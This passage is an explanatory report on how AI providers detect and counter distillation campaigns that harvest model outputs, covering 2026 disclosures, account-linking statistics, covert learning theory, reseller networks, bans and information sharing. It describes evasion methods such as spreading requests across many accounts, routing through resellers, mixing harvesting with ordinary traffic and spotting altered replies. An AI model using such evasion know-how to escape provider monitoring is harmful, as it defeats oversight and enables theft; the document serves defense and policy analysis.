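Pooling by account fails if the distiller uses many accounts. If the same 1,000 requests are spread over 100 accounts, each account averages half a flag. In Khilar's tests, a content detector identified only 12% to 31% of the accounts in a campaign, although 94% to 100% of those it identified were actually harvesting. The provider has to find other ways to link the remaining accounts.

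### Honest customers who look like distillers

The calculation for ten flags also assumes that honest customers' queries are flagged at random. But some honest customers spend all day on work that resembles harvesting, and more data from them makes them look more like harvesters.

| Honest customer | Typical traffic | What it shares with harvesting |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator testing models | Thousands of difficult problems in one format | Template, valuable skills, requests for reasoning, grading |
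| Maker of synthetic data | Many variations on one request, such as fictional patient records for testing software | Template, broad coverage of one subject |
| Batch processor | One instruction applied to every document in an archive | Volume, template, narrow task |
| Coding agent | The same instructions and tool list in every call, for hours | Volume, template, programming and tool use |

Evaluators are the hardest users to distinguish from distillers. Khilar found that the query monitors could not tell honest evaluation pipelines from distillation. Such pipelines also appear in real traffic. In one hour of a public record of requests to an AI hosting platform, 16 accounts each completed exactly 273 requests, and each used a different model. Khilar attributes this pattern to software that compares models by sending every prompt to many of them at once.

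These customers bring back the base-rate problem at the level of accounts. If a detector finds every campaign but can't distinguish it from honest users with the same traffic, then

share of alarms that are right = campaigns / (campaigns + honest look-alikes)

With ten look-alikes for every campaign, 9% of alarms are correct, as in the single-request example. Khilar derives this result for a detector of accounts that run on shared software, but it applies equally to prompts. A lower threshold for random error doesn't help, because the look-alikes' scores aren't random errors.

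Other information can help separate the two groups. A batch processor can show the archive it is working through, and an evaluator usually reuses a known test, while a distiller keeps needing new problems. But a distiller can also send public test problems, as in Khilar's simplest campaigns, so an alarm based on prompts is better used to start an inquiry than to close an account automatically.

### Covert learning and the limits of detection

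A result from cryptography suggests that better statistics alone can't always identify harvesting from the queries. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) showed in *Covert Learning* that someone can learn certain functions by using masked queries, while an observer who sees every query and answer learns almost nothing.

The simplest example is a parity function, which adds certain bits of its input and outputs 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose the secret function f adds the first and third of four bits, and the learner needs f(1000). The learner first queries random inputs and gets f(0110) = 1 and f(1011) = 0. Adding these inputs bit by bit without carrying gives the mask 1101, and adding their answers the same way gives f(1101) = 1. The learner then adds the mask to the real input, 1000, and sends the result, 0101. The answer is 0, and adding the mask's answer, 1, gives f(1000) = 1.

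The observer sees only random-looking inputs and doesn't know which of them went into the mask. With four bits, it could try every combination. The real method uses long inputs and flips a few bits of each mask at random. Finding the combination then requires solving a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN), which means recovering a secret from many equations, some of them wrong. If no efficient algorithm can do this, as Canetti and Karchmer assume, the observer can't distinguish the masked queries from random ones, while the learner, who knows the masks, can correct for the noise. Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions.

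Karchmer applied the idea to detectors in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). A detector is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches and stops clients who are copying the model. The paper proves that, if a strong version of the LPN assumption holds, no efficient detector based on the distribution of queries can be both complete and sound for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent. More computing power doesn't help the provider unless it is enough to solve the LPN problem.

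The theorem doesn't show that distillers of language models can avoid detection. It covers far simpler models, and its masked queries for decision trees are random strings of bits, which no customer would type into a chatbot. The 2023 paper extends the method to some less uniform inputs, but only for functions that depend on very few of the input bits. The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible attacker, but a detector could still catch most real ones.

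For language models, the more practical threat is a service that resells access, forwards real customers' questions and keeps the answers for training, none of which requires cryptography. Because ordinary people wrote the prompts, Khilar warns that such campaigns may be invisible to any monitor that sees only queries. Neither this warning nor Karchmer's theorem applies to payment records, network addresses or the timing of requests, which can reveal who is collecting the answers even when the questions look ordinary.

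## Coordinated harvesting campaigns and how providers respond

In 2026, three providers described harvesting campaigns they found in their own traffic. They chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't check most of it, but these accounts are the best available evidence of how detection works in practice.

| Disclosure | Accused party | Reported scale | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading |
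| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million exchanges | Agents, tool use, coding, vision |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | Coding agents, tool use |
| Google, February | None named | over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning traces |
| OpenAI, September | People working for Moonshot, for one core cluster | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days | Reasoning traces |

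OpenAI first noticed low-level activity at the start of July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI's figure of 16,000 prompts counts attempts, and 日本時事新聞 notes that it doesn't show how many succeeded.

The three campaigns against Anthropic used about 24,000 accounts, with an average of roughly 670 exchanges each. OpenAI's suspicious users sent an average of four prompts each on the two busiest days. At the 5% detection rate assumed in the previous section, an account with 670 harvesting requests would collect about 33 flags, well above the threshold of ten, while an account with four would average 0.2. But if the provider knew that the 4,000 users belonged together, it would see about 800 flags on their 16,000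 requests. The same number of honest requests would produce about 16.

### Linking the accounts

CNAS sorts the available evidence into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who pays for the account, where the request comes from, and how the account behaves over time. Anthropic used several of these to connect the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek, which shared payment methods and had identical traffic patterns with coordinated timing. Anthropic thinks the operators were load balancing, or using software to divide requests among many accounts. This speeds up collection and keeps each account's volume low, but it can leave its own pattern, such as one account stopping at its hourly limit just as another takes up the same job.

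A provider can combine such clues by updating the odds that two accounts have the same operator:

new odds = old odds × (how common the clue is among pairs with one operator / how common it is among unrelated pairs)

Suppose the odds for a random pair of accounts are 1 to 1 million. The figures in the table are invented.

| Clue | Pairs with one operator | Unrelated pairs | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
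| Same payment card | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Same network address | 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 400 |
| Matching bursts of activity | 60% | 1 in 50 | 30 |

A shared address and matching bursts together multiply the odds that the accounts have one operator by 12,000, but the probability is still only about 1%. A shared card and a shared address bring the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

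The calculation assumes that the clues are independent, and they often aren't. Colleagues at an honest company may share a card, an office address and working hours. A link therefore shows only that accounts belong together, and the provider must still check the prompts to decide whether the group is harvesting. Chaining weak links is also risky. If a provider adds everyone who shares an address with anyone already in the group, one distiller on a university network could pull in thousands of students.

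### Attributing a campaign to a company

Connecting a group of accounts to a company takes further evidence. Anthropic relied on network addresses, server details, and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. It says the metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic found this campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

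Metadata that identifies an employee is strong evidence unless someone forged it, while timing could fit any company with a similar release schedule. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions but did not publish the underlying records.

OpenAI has published even less. It says people working on behalf of Moonshot ran a core cluster of the July activity, and that it doesn't know whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to add any "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

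The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. In April, its embassy in Washington called a White House memo on distillation "pure slander," PC Gamer reports. The embassy also told reporters that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the US allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The point about distillation is correct, but it doesn't answer the charge that companies used false accounts. Outsiders can't settle that charge without the account records.

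The ministry was responding to the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

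The advisory says DeepSeek harvested data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek harvested includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use. These problems make the lists weak evidence about how any particular model was trained, though they don't refute the main accusation.

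### How much the harvested data was worth

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million Claude exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. By the same method, Google's 100,000 prompts would have produced 1 billion to 2.5 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated the whole fine-tuning set for DeepSeek-R1 at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the Claude data would exceed that set by orders of magnitude.

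Of the three companies, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges and MiniMax for about four-fifths. If both companies' exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek collected 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's fine-tuning set contained, and MiniMax collected more than 100 billion.

Token counts don't show how much the student models improved. CNAS concedes that measuring the gain directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the harvested data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The indirect evidence is ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because a distiller can easily target programming and science, but so could a decision to spend limited resources on commercially useful work. CNAS still considers the evidence sufficient for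 governments to act, partly because the companies probably wouldn't run such large campaigns if they gained nothing.

The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes AI companies' complaints about data theft as odd. That objection is about whether providers deserve sympathy, not whether the campaigns took place.

### How resale networks hide a campaign

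Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A distiller in China can still buy access from a transfer station, a business that resells access to American models without permission. CNAS found a mature market in which free software handles the accounts and billing, rented servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore forward the requests, and shops on Chinese marketplaces sell the access. The largest reseller of Claude access had made more than 50,000 sales.

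When a customer sends a prompt, the station's software chooses an account with unused allowance and passes the prompt through a rented server. The reply returns the same way. The provider sees the station's payment details and the server's address, but nothing that identifies the customer. If the provider bans the account, the software moves on to the next one. The three US agencies also describe automatic switching between routes to a model, which lets a distiller blocked on a provider's own API continue through a cloud platform.

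Most customers of a transfer station use it for ordinary work, such as translation or programming, and their traffic helps hide a distiller's. Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed harvesting with unrelated requests. Tests by Liu and colleagues showed that harvesting is harder to detect when it makes up a smaller share of the traffic, so a station could hide a campaign better by attracting more ordinary customers. Those customers also help pay for the accounts. However, the station can't hide the prompts themselves, because the model has to read them.

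Legitimate intermediaries can hide a distiller unintentionally. Services such as OpenRouter, which CNAS calls token mixers, let developers reach many models through one API. These services may send requests under their own credentials, so a harvesting request looks to the provider like any other request from OpenRouter. Cloud companies can also limit what a provider sees. Someone who uses Claude through Amazon sends the prompts to Amazon, which promises customers not to share them with Anthropic, the model's developer. This promise protects businesses with confidential documents, but it may leave Anthropic with little or no view of a campaign on that platform.

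### What bans achieve

许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. OpenAI removes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose sharply over the summer of 2026. OpenAI looks for connections between requests and accounts, then closes the whole network. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI wants distillers to get less material, more slowly and at greater cost.

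The effect on cost depends on how much an account collects before the ban:

extra cost per reply = price of an account / replies collected before the ban

Suppose a new account costs $10 and can collect 200 replies an hour. If it lasts 30 days, it collects 144,000 replies and adds less than a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each. If the provider closes it after two hours, it collects only 400 replies and adds 2.5 cents to the cost of each. At that rate, collecting 16 million replies would take 40,000 accounts and cost $400,000, which might deter a small developer but which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

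Resellers plan for these losses. CloseAI, a large transfer station, lists a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that within hours, new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic had banned. Bans therefore work best when the provider also finds the cards, servers and sign-up methods behind the accounts, since these may be harder to replace than an email address. After the July campaign, OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring.

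The number of bans is a poor measure of success. OpenAI's summer increase could mean that it got better at finding distillers, that there were more of them, or that the same distillers opened more accounts after each ban. A better measure would compare how much material a known campaign collected before and after the provider stepped in. Anthropic's estimate of a 90 to 99 percent fall in harvested data, discussed earlier, comes closer, but it reflects the protection of reasoning as well as bans.

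Closing whole networks also makes mistakes more serious. If a provider closes 10,000 accounts a week and 1% of them belong to honest customers, it wrongly closes 100 accounts a week. These mistakes would often come in groups, because one mistaken link can lead the provider to close every account connected through it. A company that loses its account may also lose a product that depends on it, which is far worse than a single blocked request.

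### Checking customers and limiting their use

A provider can try to block false accounts before they send any requests. Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that distillers exploited most often. These programs serve people who may have little money or business history, so stricter checks fall on the applicants least able to meet them, such as graduate students and newly founded companies with few documents to show. A transfer station can avoid the checks by buying an account from someone who has already passed them.

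Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Identity checks also put users' privacy at risk. A provider that holds identity documents alongside payment details and prompts can link a person's name to questions about their health or work, and a breach could expose all of it.

Regional limits are hard to enforce. They may stop a company that pays with a Chinese card from a Chinese address, but the company can use a transfer station to change both. The provider can block a station's servers, but operators replace them quickly, and some of the same infrastructure carries legitimate business traffic. The limits also exclude honest developers in China, some of whom then turn to the stations, where their ordinary traffic helps hide distillers.

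Usage caps limit how much each account can collect. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with usage far out of proportion to their price. The second sign matters because Chinese companies, according to the agencies, buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If the maximum usage on a $200 subscription would cost $2,000 at API prices, a distiller that uses all of it gets a 90% discount. But an honest developer who runs coding agents all day may use a subscription just as heavily, and a startup may reach its limit on the day it launches a product.

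Anthropic sets tighter caps on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. This affects fewer honest customers than capping every new account would, but it works only after Anthropic has recognized the attempts.

OpenAI has also put more responsibility on intermediaries. Since November 20, 2026, businesses have needed its approval to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not to use the models only for features in their own apps. According to 日本時事新聞, the rules that took effect that day in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also prohibit using its models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. Transfer stations will probably ignore these rules, but the approval process lets OpenAI ask legitimate resellers to check their customers.

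The agencies' most unusual recommendation is that a provider subtly alter its replies when it suspects harvesting, which is output perturbation limited to suspicious traffic. They also report that distillers use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A distiller that notices bad replies can discard them or switch accounts, but an honest customer flagged by mistake may trust the altered replies.

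### Sharing what each company sees

If a distiller sends the same set of prompts through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each company sees only part of the campaign, perhaps too little to cross its detection threshold. Together they could recognize the shared template or payment card.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun exchanging information about distillation, as Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports. After the July campaign, OpenAI told the Frontier Model Forum and others about the weakness the distillers had used, which it said was also present in other companies' models. Sharing weaknesses may be more useful than sharing any other kind of information, because a company that learns of one can fix it before anyone exploits it, whereas a list of banned accounts goes out of date within days.

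In the April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers. The White House said it would share its information with AI companies and help them coordinate. Intelligence agencies may know who owns a reseller's servers, which a provider usually can't learn from its own logs.

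Companies could compare prompts without revealing them by exchanging hashes, the short codes described earlier. CNAS proposes a shared database modeled on one that technology companies use to find terrorist content. If two providers recorded the same hash, they would know they had received the same text. But a distiller who fills a template with new problems would never produce a match. The companies would have to identify the fixed part of the template and hash that instead.

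Legal uncertainty slows this work. Rivals that exchange information about customers may worry about antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what US providers may disclose about users' messages and records. The act has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear how much industry-wide sharing this covers. CNAS wants regulators to confirm that companies may exchange technical signs of distillation, without personal information about legitimate users.

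That condition matters because sharing can spread a mistake. If one provider wrongly lists a customer's payment details and three others act on the list, the customer loses access to four services. Companies would need a way to withdraw entries and an appeals process that covered every member.

The Frontier Model Forum's coverage was also incomplete. When CNAS published its report in June 2026, the Forum didn't include xAI, the developer of Grok, or routing services such as OpenRouter. The US agencies later listed Grok among the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had distilled.

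### Lost revenue and the least protected provider

Distillers pay for their tokens, so a provider that stops them loses sales. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. At an illustrative average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. A few trillion would be a small loss next to the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. But even two trillion tokens would be five times Lambert's highest estimate for the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, which suggests that the earlier disclosure covered only a small part of the demand.

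Anthropic argues that providers have a financial incentive not to stop distillation, since defenses are expensive and distillers are paying customers. Developers at least have a reason to protect their lead. Cloud companies and resellers bear much of the cost of policing their customers but get little of the benefit, because they don't depend on any one model staying ahead. CNAS points out that the large clouds also sell access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

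This is why Anthropic warns that distillers will move to whichever provider has the weakest protection. The US advisory makes this plausible, since it accuses both DeepSeek and Moonshot of using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. But another company's model isn't always a good substitute. Suppose a distiller could train a student to score 80% on some test with the best teacher, and 72% with a less protected one. Switching would lower the student's score by 8 points, so protecting the best model would still help. If the student could reach 79% with the less protected teacher, that protection would make almost no difference.

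Distillers seem to want the newest models. MiniMax, for example, quickly switched to a new Claude model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. The only case that involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, was a distillation case. The advisory separately accuses Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

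The problem is worse when the less protected service offers the same model. A distiller that moves from Anthropic's API to a cloud platform with weaker checks still gets outputs of the same quality. Providers should therefore close such gaps before trying to persuade every rival to adopt the same defenses. OpenAI has urged other developers to agree on common enforcement standards with their partners, to check for leaked reasoning in tool calls as well as answers, and to retest old attacks whenever they update their safeguards.

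Joint action has so far spread warnings and similar defenses, including the limits on stored reasoning that both OpenAI and Anthropic now use. No one seems to have publicly measured whether it has reduced harvesting across the industry. Companies that already share signs of distillation could measure this. If Anthropic closed a network, for instance, the others could check whether the same templates or payment details appeared in their own traffic over the following weeks.

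Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has argued that technology can solve the problem. OpenAI still supports sanctions on foreign distillers and tighter controls on chip exports. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios expects better detection to weaken companies that depend on distillation, and that he has argued their models' abilities may not hold up. But CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a skill, others can learn it from that developer's model instead of the original teacher. If that model has open weights, they can run it on their own machines, where no provider can see their queries or close their accounts.
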